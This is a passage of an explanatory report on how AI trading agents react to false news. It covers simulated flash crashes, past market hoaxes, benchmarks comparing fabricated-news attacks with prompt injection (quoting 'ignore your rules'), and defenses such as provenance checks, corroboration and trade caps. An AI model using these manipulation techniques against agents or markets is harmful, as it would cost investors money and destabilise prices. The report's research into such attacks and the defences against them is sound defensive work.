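The agent counts apply to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September, though those 1,500 would all have to trade one stock on one model's decisions to have the same effect.

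That comparison probably makes the danger look closer than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, whereas Finder's figures for November imply only about $8,000 in total trades per Robinhood agent account. If a typical agent held $3,000 of the stock, it would take 15,000 agents to reach $45 million. Those agents would also have to hold the same company's shares and receive the news within minutes of each other. Nobody has published data on how often real agents' holdings overlap that much.

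Other assumptions make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its value traders always know what the asset is worth and never run out of money. In a real market, potential buyers may wait after an alarming headline because they don't know whether it is true. The simulated headline also has almost no effect on anyone except the agents, although people and conventional algorithms would probably react too. The simulation can therefore show how a crash could develop and which controls interrupt it, but not how likely a crash is or how many agents it would take to cause one in a particular stock.

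There is also some evidence that language models herd less than other AI. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Investors run by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound, while those run by language models never did. When the investments were of middling quality, the language models' decisions varied and were hard to predict.

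The two experiments are compatible. Anand and colleagues varied the true state of the fund, and language models interpreted that information sensibly. Wang and Saxena gave their agents false information, and the agents responded to it in much the same way. If a model's judgement depends on its context, many copies given the same false context can make the same error.

### Why the exchange's pause did not start

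US exchanges use a circuit breaker called Limit Up-Limit Down for individual stocks. In Wang and Saxena's version, which uses the settings for large stocks, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average price fell along with the current price. Suppose a price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. By the end, the average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band, 5% below the average, is $91.96, so the price is still just inside the band. If the same fall happened in one second, the average would still be about $100, and the price would hit the edge at $95.

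With this circuit breaker in place, 400 DeepSeek agents still lowered the price by 8.2% after the headline, and their investors lost 4.8% of their holdings. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused twice per run on average, and the price fell 12.9% instead of 17.3%. The agents' orders waited in a queue during each pause and still traded when the market reopened. An automatic halt on the agents can start earlier because it is triggered by a sharp move within one minute. It also lets everyone else keep trading, including the buyers who bring the price back up.

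### The Bank of England's question

In the June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a design. Breeden also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, which would be meant to keep the selling from starting.

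A switch for "faulty AI" would be hard to operate because the operator would need to know which orders came from AI agents. The price alone does not show who caused a fall, and the simulated headline crash had the same shape as the crash of 2010. A trigger that depends on finding a fault could also miss cases where no agent is faulty. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's November assessment recognised that many agents could amplify market swings even if each one worked as intended.

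The automatic halt in the simulation avoids this problem, because each agent follows a fixed rule on prices and nobody has to find the cause. A broker could add its own rule for all the agents on its platform. If 200 of them tried to sell the same stock within four minutes, the broker could pause or slow those orders before they reached the exchange. The broker would need no information from other brokers, but the rule wouldn't cover agents on other platforms.

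The need for a market-wide switch may not be immediate. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that posed a risk to the whole system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). Business Quarter reported a similar view in November. It also described an October survey by the Bank and the FCA in which 46% of respondents to the full survey used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services broadly, so the figures for trading may differ.

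Central banks are studying the problem through Project Logos, a simulated market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, to find the conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike. The project's poster adds that they will explore ways to change the agents' behaviour.

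The project has not published any findings. BIS listed it as ongoing in June, and Business Quarter still described it as under way on 27 November. It studies how managers divide a portfolio between investments rather than crashes that last minutes, so its results may be more useful for understanding herding than for setting the threshold for a halt.

### Objections to a shared switch

A halt can stop people from trading when they need to. If shares fall during a halt, an investor who bought them with borrowed money cannot sell them to repay the loan. This objection is stronger for a market-wide halt than for a halt on agents, because customers whose agents have stopped could still sell the shares themselves in the broker's app.

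Wang and Saxena partly answer this by running a version in which the asset's value really did fall by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the halt and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value, so an investor who could wait was better off with the halt. But the recovery depended on value traders who knew the new value and had enough money to buy. The result also does not apply to investors who need cash during the halt.

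A switch may also speed up selling before it triggers. If traders expect a stop after a 7% fall, they have a reason to sell at 5% while they still can, and their sales make the stop more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The simulation could not test it because its agents had no information about the halt. Real agents could read about a published threshold, and their customers could tell them to sell before the market reaches it. A halt that depends on recent volatility is harder to anticipate than one set at a fixed percentage, but a trader with the same price data could still estimate the trigger.

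Halting agents also stops those that would have bought. Gemini's agents bought some of the dips, and a real market may come to depend on such buyers. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. If agents provided much of that supply, halting them all could deepen a fall in prices. The simulated market did not have this problem because its value traders were never halted.

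An attacker can also exploit a sensitive trigger. In a thinly traded stock, a few deliberate sales could freeze every agent that uses the same rule, and the attacker could then trade without them. Loosening the threshold or ignoring very small trades makes this attack more expensive.

If one price fall freezes hundreds of agents in the same second, a fixed ten-minute halt also releases them in the same second, perhaps with the same false headline still in their notes. Brokers could let agents resume at random times over the ten minutes after the halt, which would spread out any remaining sales, as the varied clocks did.

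## How false reports move AI traders

The headline crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation began with one false report. Similar reports moved real markets long before language models could trade. Researchers have since shown several of them to AI models to see which ones lead the models to trade.

### Five hoaxes that reached real markets

| Hoax | Channel | Price effect | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
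| Emulex, August 2000 | Press-release service, then financial news services | Shares down 59% in 16 minutes | 59 minutes, when trading stopped |
| Associated Press, April 2013 | The news agency's own Twitter account | Main US indexes down about 1% | 5 minutes |
| Eli Lilly, November 2022 | Impostor Twitter account with a paid checkmark | Unclear | A few hours |
| Pentagon explosion, May 2023 | Facebook, then Twitter accounts with checkmarks | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Under two hours from an early Twitter post |
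| Tariff pause, April 2025 | X, then CNBC and Reuters | $2.4 trillion swing in ten minutes | 22 minutes |

On 25 August 2000 Internet Wire, a service that distributes companies' press releases, published a false one in the name of Emulex, which made equipment that connects computers to data storage. According to the release, Emulex's chief executive had resigned and the company would restate a reported profit as a loss. According to the SEC (2000), the release came out at 9:30, but the share price fell most steeply after a news service's headline at 10:13. The price then dropped from $103.94 to $43.00 before Nasdaq halted trading (SEC, 2001).

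Bloomberg and Dow Jones were among the services that repeated the story, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000). Internet Wire's policy was to call a company before publishing its release, but Emulex said nobody had called. An investor who sold 100 shares at the low got $4,300 for stock worth $10,575 at that day's close. A Nasdaq spokesman said the exchange could not cancel trades made before the halt. The hoaxer, who had bet that the price would fall, made about $241,000 and later pleaded guilty to fraud.

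In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m., according to the broadcaster KQED. Prices fell within three minutes, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data cited by Daily Maverick (2013). The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12, and the market recovered. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, the feed that other news outlets rely on. Comparing the tweet with the wire would have raised doubts at once.

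The Eli Lilly case is weaker evidence that a hoax can move a price. A Twitter account with the drug company's name and logo announced that insulin was now free. *No, insulin is not free* (Mollman, 2022) explains that the account's checkmark cost $8 a month, although the mark had previously meant that Twitter considered an account legitimate. 340B Report's *Fake Lilly Twitter Account Tweets “Insulin Is Free Now”* says that the shares fell from about $360 to $346 within 20 minutes of the post on Thursday afternoon. But Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly gets caught up in Twitter mess* dates a 4.5% fall to Friday, by which time Lilly had corrected the claim. Other healthcare stocks fell at the same time, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Elon Musk and Eli Lilly*, so the tweet may have contributed little to Lilly's fall.

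The false photo of an explosion near the Pentagon first appeared on Facebook. *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (Saliba, 2023) reports that a Twitter account with a checkmark shared it at about 8:42 a.m., before the stock market opened. It also spread through the Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and a paid account called "Bloomberg Feed" that had no link to Bloomberg News, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The S&P 500 dipped just after 10 a.m. The local fire department denied the explosion just before 10:30, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the index quickly rebounded. An investigator had noticed that nobody else had posted pictures or eyewitness accounts of the blast, which would be odd for a large explosion at a busy site.

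### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

The tariff headline began with a real interview. At about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days, and Hassett replied that the president would decide. By 10:11, a small X account had turned this into a statement that Trump was considering the pause for every country except China (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*).

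Two minutes later an account called "Walter Bloomberg", which has 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same words. CNBC put them on screen while its presenters were still looking for the source. By 10:19 Reuters had issued an alert citing CNBC, according to WTTW's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025). The White House denied the report at 10:33, but Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until 12:28 p.m. The $2.4 trillion swing had occurred by 10:18, before the Reuters alert and the denial. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) takes the $2.4 trillion figure from Dow Jones data.

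Prices started rising at 10:09, before the first known X post. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the rise was one reason for treating the headline as credible. If traders were already buying on the rumour, their purchases made it look true. A trading agent that receives a headline along with recent prices can make the same mistake of treating a price change as confirmation, when other readers of the headline may have caused it.

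### Hoaxes from trusted names

A simple source check accepts any report from a source on a trusted list. It would have accepted the AP tweet, which came from AP's real account, and the tariff headline once CNBC and Reuters carried it. It would probably have accepted the Emulex release too, because Emulex was a client of Internet Wire.

The impostor accounts would have passed a check of only the displayed name and the checkmark. A check of the exact account handle would have done better, since Lilly's real account was @LillyPad. Wang and Saxena conclude that all four hoaxes they replayed, the ones from 2000 to 2023, would probably have passed a check of the source label alone.

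### How three models answered false reports

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the fake headline about an SEC investigation named no source. Each model answered 162 times with that headline present. The researchers then showed the same models the four older hoaxes, again 162 times each, with every hoax attributed to the source where it originally appeared. The table gives the share of answers that were sell orders.

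| False report | OpenAI's Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with one name changed | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna and DeepSeek reacted to two other kinds of bad company news much as they did to the unsourced headline. They also reacted similarly when the news came in a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the situation and a risk manager urged caution. Luna sold in at least 20 of 27 answers for each combination, and DeepSeek in at least 25. When the longer prompt contained no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 answers, so most of the sales were a response to the news.

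Luna was the most cautious. It held its shares in 318 of its 324 answers to the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those it wrote that the item needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the press release and usually on a headline with no source, so its caution did not depend only on how well sourced a report was. Luna may look for confirmation of dramatic public events but take ordinary bad news about a company at face value, or it may have recognised the older hoaxes. The experiment did not separate these two explanations.

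The models had to choose an order using only the information they were given, so these figures measure how they respond to a report in isolation. An agent that can search the web might look for a second report first. The figures are less informative about an agent whose software looks for confirmation before every trade.

### The hoax that Gemini remembered

The original AP tweet named Barack Obama, who was president in 2013. For the main test, Wang and Saxena replaced his name with "the President" and changed nothing else. Gemini sold in 96% of its answers to the edited tweet, but in only 28% of its answers to the original. In 98 of the 116 answers to the original in which it did not sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

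Gemini appears to have recognised a famous text from its training data rather than assessed the claim on its merits. Both versions describe the same attack, so the edit should otherwise have made little difference. The old name could also have helped Gemini, since Obama was no longer president when it answered. Neither clue would be available for a new hoax, so a firm that tests its agent on well-known hoaxes may overestimate how well it is protected.

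Models also memorize prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero. An agent tested on a past crisis may therefore have been trained on data that includes the outcome.

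### Fabricated news and injected instructions

A false report differs from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions, such as "ignore your rules", in text that a model will read. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two in October, in a benchmark of about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The simulated attacker could only post text where the agent would read it. An attack succeeded if it changed the action or the number of shares in the agent's order from what the agent would have decided without it.

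Fabricated news succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs, and injected instructions in 14% of 3,000. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times with no attack, the trade order never changed, so chance does not explain the difference. They attribute it to the trading agent's fixed goal, which conflicts with an instruction to abandon it but not with false news, because the agent is meant to act on news.

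The comparison is limited because a quarter of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Excluding those instructions, the success rate for prompt injection rises to 16%, still far below the 62% for false news. More importantly, prompt injection could still be the greater risk for an agent with wider execution authority, because an injected instruction might make it transfer money or change its own settings, whereas false news leads to a trade.

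The success rate for false news ranged from 34% to 87%, depending on the stock. The agent was much better at recognizing that a report was about a different company than at judging whether a report about the right company was true. Reports about other companies changed only 7% of its decisions. In one case, removing surface signs of credibility without changing the claim reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. Genuine breaking news has those signs too, so a filter that rejected reports with them would also reject real news.

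Adding more news did not help either. The researchers surrounded one false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed the agent's decision every time. But the added headlines were general market commentary that did not contradict the false claim. Genuine reports disputing it might have had more effect.

How much a single investor gained or lost depended on what the market did after a false report caused a trade. In a replay of two months of real prices, false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares for an account with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. On average, a single false report changed the account's final value little. Repeated false bad news left accounts $309 worse off on average. Repeated false good news left them $1,309 better off, mainly because one stock rose sharply, but it also exposed them to larger falls along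 the way.

### Results for newer models

The main agent in the October benchmark ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Wang and Saxena chose it because a retail investor would want something fast and cheap. But Robinhood and Coinbase customers can connect current versions of ChatGPT or Claude, so the 62% should not be read as the rate for today's agents.

A smaller test covered two larger OpenAI models. It used five of the strongest attacks on five stocks, three times each.

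| Type of false information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Vague claims about investors' mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Invented agreement between sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The invented indicators never worked on GPT-4o. The prompt also contained the stock's real indicators, so the model could detect the mismatch. The model had nothing similar to check a false event against, and that attack still worked 93% of the time. The researchers conclude that a more capable model is better at checking whether its inputs agree, but that a new event needs outside confirmation.

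GPT-5 fits this explanation only partly. It was much less likely than GPT-4o to act on a false event but more likely to accept invented indicators that the prompt contradicted, so the results do not show a steady improvement from one model to the next. Most of the percentages are each based on 15 answers, and GPT-5's answers may also vary without any attack, so small differences are weak evidence.

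Another test compared models from three companies, using 12 false reports that had worked well against the main agent. One version of the test labeled the false item as hostile, and the other showed it as an ordinary headline at the top of the news.

| Model | Labelled as hostile | Ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
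| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appeared immune to labelled attacks, but almost half of its decisions changed when the label was removed. A real hoax has no such label, so a test that uses one can make a model look safer than it is. The 62% figure also comes from labelled attacks, which suggests that the same agent would do worse with a real news feed.

The newest models in the two Wang and Saxena studies are gpt-5.6-luna, gemini-3.5-flash and deepseek-v4-flash, from the September test. No published test appears to cover how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 trade on false news. These models may do better, particularly when a report contradicts other information they can see.

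Current flagship models have done well on a related task, telling AI-written articles from human-written ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on 1,000 news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026. Judged against the labels of a specialised detector, Claude Fable 5.2 identified 95% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 78% and wrongly flagged 0.5%. But knowing whether an AI wrote an article doesn't establish whether the article is true. The detector classed 188 of the 1,000 articles as AI-written, and an AI can write up a real event. A person can also invent one, as the Emulex hoaxer did in 2000.

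### Why text alone cannot settle whether an event happened

Suppose a headline reports that the $50 manufacturer's chief executive has resigned. A model that sees only the headline cannot tell whether the report is true, however capable the model is, because a false report could use exactly the same words. The model's training data end before the event, so they cannot help. The model can estimate how likely such a resignation is, but that estimate is not evidence that this one took place.

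Many hoaxes contain a clue, such as an impossible date or a wrong name, and a better model will catch more of these hoaxes. When hoaxes contain no such clue, a detector can catch more of them only by also rejecting more true reports.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested whether four AI models used to forecast events could identify fabricated news passages when shown them individually. The models flagged 92% to 100% of the fabricated passages, but also 20% to 68% of the genuine ones, with an overall rate of 46% for genuine passages. If a feed contained 10 false items and 990 true ones, a filter with those rates would remove at least nine of the false items and about 455 of the true ones. Although the models flagged most fabrications when asked, they still used the fabricated event as a reason in their forecasts when nobody asked about it.

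Several false articles can be even more persuasive. In an example from *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a model estimated a 15% chance that Tether, a company that issues a digital dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. After it read five fabricated articles about the company's reserves, its estimate rose to 95%, and it described the articles as confirmed developments. Tether did not become insolvent. The articles agreed because they were all part of the same attack, but the model could not detect this from their text.

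Judging a report by how plausible it seems can lead to rejecting true reports and accepting false ones. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos only by their content classified a real construction accident as fake because the injury seemed so improbable. The tariff headline was false but plausible. On 9 April, two days after the White House called it fake news, Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China.

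An agent that ignores every unconfirmed report can also lose money. Wang and Saxena write in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that a company's share price typically falls 6.5% after news of an SEC investigation. If the report is true, an agent that holds $15,000 of the shares and waits for confirmation could lose about $975.

An agent that trades slowly may lose little by ignoring news. In a replay of three periods of the US stock market, Wang had agents trade once a week and found that two models earned as much without headlines as with them. An investor could remove news from such an agent's input, and false headlines would then affect it only through their effect on prices.

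## Checking information against several sources

A trading agent cannot tell from a report's wording whether the event happened. It needs to check where the report came from and confirm the event with a source that did not copy the report. None of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed combines these two checks.

### From a headline to a trade

Suppose an agent manages a $100,000 account that includes 300 of the manufacturer's shares, worth $15,000. A headline then reports that the SEC is investigating the company. The software around the agent can check the report in six steps:

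1. Identify the claim and the company. The software reduces the headline to a statement that is either true or false ("the SEC has opened an investigation into this company"). It then matches the name to a stock symbol, since companies can have similar names.
2. Find the first publication. The software follows links and credits from each article back to the earliest one.
3. Check provenance. It confirms that the earliest article really came from the publisher whose name it carries.
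4. Look for a source that did not copy the first. A reporter who has seen a letter from the SEC is such a source, but a website that cites the first article is not.
5. Compare the claim with filings and prices. US companies' official reports are in EDGAR, the SEC's public database.
6. Set the largest trade that the evidence supports.

A company filing that confirms a reported investigation is strong evidence, but the absence of a filing proves little, because companies do not have to announce every investigation. Price moves are weaker evidence, since the headline reporting the investigation may have caused them.

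A language model can do the reading and searching, but ordinary software should check where information came from and set the trade size. Otherwise a false article can influence how the model judges it.

### Provenance that an attacker cannot forge

A publisher's name on an article is easy to fake. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, researchers attributed the same false articles to major news agencies, obscure sites or common outlets. The AI forecaster's estimates moved by about 21 percentage points whichever type of source was named.

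Without a filter, five false articles pushed 74% of the forecasts they targeted past the 50% mark. The researchers then added a filter that admitted only the 2,000 most common publishers. This cut the rate to 14% for articles from obscure sites, about what chance alone produced. When the researchers put the names of permitted publishers on the same articles, the rate rose to 77%.

The software therefore must check something that an attacker cannot write into the article. It can fetch the report from the publisher's web domain. It can also check a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the text.

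In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena suggest a stricter rule, that an agent act only on claims the company itself has signed, such as claims with an EDGAR filing number. They note that the infrastructure for this does not exist yet and that true early reports would have no signature either.

A signature also proves only who published a claim, so a hoax from a hijacked account, like the Associated Press tweet, could still pass.

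### Copies that look like confirmation

Two sources are independent if each gathered its information separately. Many news reports are not independent. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many possible matches.

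They labelled 150 of the matched pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news-agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, eight reproduced a press release and one was an aggregator's copy. The remaining 27 were false matches, mostly pages that shared standard text such as a login notice.

Metales and colleagues also tested whether AI models treat copies as confirmation. They invented people, wrote false claims about them and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of false claims each model accepted.

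| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

These models are older than today's leading ones, and two of them are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four, rejected every false claim when given a note that the copies shared a source. Without the note, it accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings, and someone can write such a note only if they already know about the shared source.

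A safer method is to group the copies first and show the model one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on about 15,000 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9% when the reports were plain copies, 14% when an AI had reworded them and 34% when the AI had also added invented details. Grouping also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

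The main difficulty is detecting copied articles. Software that compared short sequences of words caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 AI rewrites. A second test checked whether an article named people, places or organisations that the earlier one had not, since a rewrite rarely adds any. It caught most AI rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one. Neither test can detect outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately.

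Different wording is poor evidence that two reports are independent. A better sign is that the second report includes original reporting, such as an interview or a document that the first did not have. An attacker can invent those details too, so the second report also needs a provenance check.

### What a second report is worth

Probability theory shows how much difference copying makes. Suppose the chance that the SEC is investigating the manufacturer is 5% before any report appears. The odds are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each report changes them as follows:

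new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. An outlet would publish the story 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The report is ten times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. If a second outlet with the same record reports the story independently, the odds rise to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

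Now suppose the second outlet copies the first half the time, without checking, and does its own reporting the other half.

| How the second report comes about | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The outlet copies the first report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The outlet reports independently | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.525 |

The second report is now only about 1.43 times (0.75 ÷ 0.525) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 10:19 to about 14.3:19, which is a probability of about 43%. It would take seven such outlets, each deciding separately whether to copy, to add as much evidence as one independent report.

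If the second outlet publishes nothing, the probability falls from 34% to about 22%. The fall is the same whether or not the outlet sometimes copies, because an outlet that publishes nothing has not copied. A system searching for a second source should therefore record which outlets had time to cover the story and did not.

The inputs to this calculation are guesses, and the tenfold ratio for the first report is the most doubtful. Posting a false story is easy, so an anonymous account might publish false claims as readily as true ones. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 5%. Provenance helps because it links the report to a publisher whose past accuracy the agent's operator can measure.

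### The cost of waiting

Waiting for confirmation costs the agent $975 if the report is true and selling at once would have avoided the whole 6.5% fall. Selling on a false report costs $780, assuming the same 5.2% loss as in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crash. The expected cost of each choice is its loss multiplied by the probability of that loss.

| Evidence | Probability that the claim is true | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of selling at once |
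|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 34% | $336 | $511 |
| A second report that may be a copy | 43% | $418 | $445 |
| A second, independent report | 84% | $819 | $125 |

The two costs are equal at a probability of about 44%. An agent that treated the possible copy as an independent report would put the probability at 84% and sell, even though waiting would be slightly better.

Selling without waiting is sometimes the better choice. An agent that sells alone, rather than alongside hundreds of others, might lose only 1%, or $150, before it can buy the shares back. Selling would then be better at any probability above about 13%, so a single report would be enough. But a customer cannot know in advance how many other agents will sell.

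The length of the wait matters too. Half an hour would have been long enough to see the corrections to the Associated Press tweet of 2013 and the tariff headline of 2025, but not the correction to the false Emulex release, which stood for 59 minutes. Looking for a second source also takes time, and Wang and Saxena point out that the extra model calls come just when fast news is losing its value.

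### Trade size that depends on the evidence

A limit can allow an agent to make a small trade on weak evidence and a larger one as the evidence improves, so the agent does not have to choose between selling everything and waiting. For the $100,000 account, the limits might be as follows.

| Evidence | Largest trade | Shares the agent could sell |
|---|---|---|
| One unconfirmed report | 2% of the portfolio, or $2,000 | 40 |
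| Two independent reports | 10%, or $10,000 | 200 |
| A company filing | The account's ordinary limits | All 300, in two orders |

If the report is false, selling 40 shares costs about $104 instead of $780. If it is true and confirmation comes only after the price has fallen, the agent loses $845 on the shares it kept, compared with $975 if it had sold none. The limit makes the loss from a hoax much smaller but removes most of the benefit of a quick sale.

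It also reduces the harm when many agents read the same hoax. If each agent in the simulated headline crash had sold 40 shares instead of 300, the price would have fallen by about 80 cents instead of $5.80 under the market's price rule.

Wang and Saxena describe a version in which software calculates a trust score from 0 to 1, using the agent's market data, a table of company names and the agreement between sources. The cap on the trade is proportional to the score. If a fully trusted item could move 10% of the portfolio, an item with a score of 0.2 could move 2%. Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt such limits early because little new infrastructure is needed, but they have not tested the limits.

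The cap has to apply to the claim rather than to each report or order. Otherwise the agent could sell 40 shares on the first report and 40 more on each repost. A separate cap on all trades based on unconfirmed news would limit an attacker who invents several stories at once.

The software also has to identify which trades depend on the news. An agent that has read the headline may give a different reason for selling, such as reducing risk. The simplest solution is to apply the small cap to all the agent's trades in that company while its inputs include an unconfirmed report about the company. This will sometimes delay unrelated trades.

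### Several agents reading one feed

Some trading systems divide the work among several AI agents, which might seem to provide a second opinion on the news. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements, attacking each one 200 times with five types of false information across eight stocks.

| Arrangement | How it reaches a decision | Attacks that changed the trade |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | It reads the news and decides | 75% |
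| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who briefs the trader | 28% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which briefs the trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the record | 74% |

The false story appeared in an analyst's output in every run of all three group arrangements, but the arrangements differed in what reached the trader. The aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' assessments and the stock's real indicators, then passed on a cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until they appeared to agree, and the trader acted on that agreement.

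All the analysts read the same feed, so none could check whether another outlet had confirmed the story. The 9% shows the value of comparing a claim with other data about the stock, but checking claims across separate feeds remains untested.

The aggregator's caution could also lead it to play down dramatic reports that are true, which the comparison did not measure. When there was no attack, the aggregator made the same decisions as the single agent, but only one of the eight stocks led to a trade.

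Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, got less encouraging results from a central decision-maker. Their three analysts read different material (prices, social-media posts and news), and most of the attacks reached only one analyst. They counted the days when an attack produced the trade it aimed for, excluding days when the system would have made that trade anyway. These are the results for false news with analysts and decision-makers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

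| Arrangement | False news meant to cause a sale | False news meant to cause a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44% |
| One agent combines their reports | 5.6% | 24% |

The vote failed so often on purchases because, on 45% of those days, at least one of the other analysts already wanted to buy, so one corrupted vote was enough for a majority. When the attack reached two of the three analysts, it succeeded 69% of the time. With Qwen models, false news caused a purchase 67% of the time when one agent combined the reports.

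Every group arrangement still did better than a single agent across the attacks meant to cause a purchase. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also found that a suitable arrangement can weaken the effect of false social-media posts. How the combining agent uses the reports may matter more than the number of analysts. Wang and Saxena's aggregator compared the claim with other evidence, whereas the central agent in Na and colleagues' system averaged the reports.

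The number of agents can also make the evidence seem greater than it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents using the same type of model, documents or tools may provide much less independent information than the number of messages implies. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that ten similar AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

### Combining several price feeds

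Numbers also need corroboration, so a trading agent can take prices for the same asset from several feeds and use the median, the middle value when they are sorted. With three feeds, one can be wrong by any amount and the median will still lie within the range of the correct prices. In general, 2*f* + 1 feeds tolerate *f* faulty ones, so five feeds tolerate two. An average lacks this protection because one extreme value can move it any distance.

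A failure at the crypto exchange Binance shows the risk of relying too much on one source for a price. A crash in crypto prices on 10 October 2025 wiped out a record $19 billion of positions bought with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Some Binance customers had used USDe, a digital token meant to trade at about $1, as security for their borrowing.

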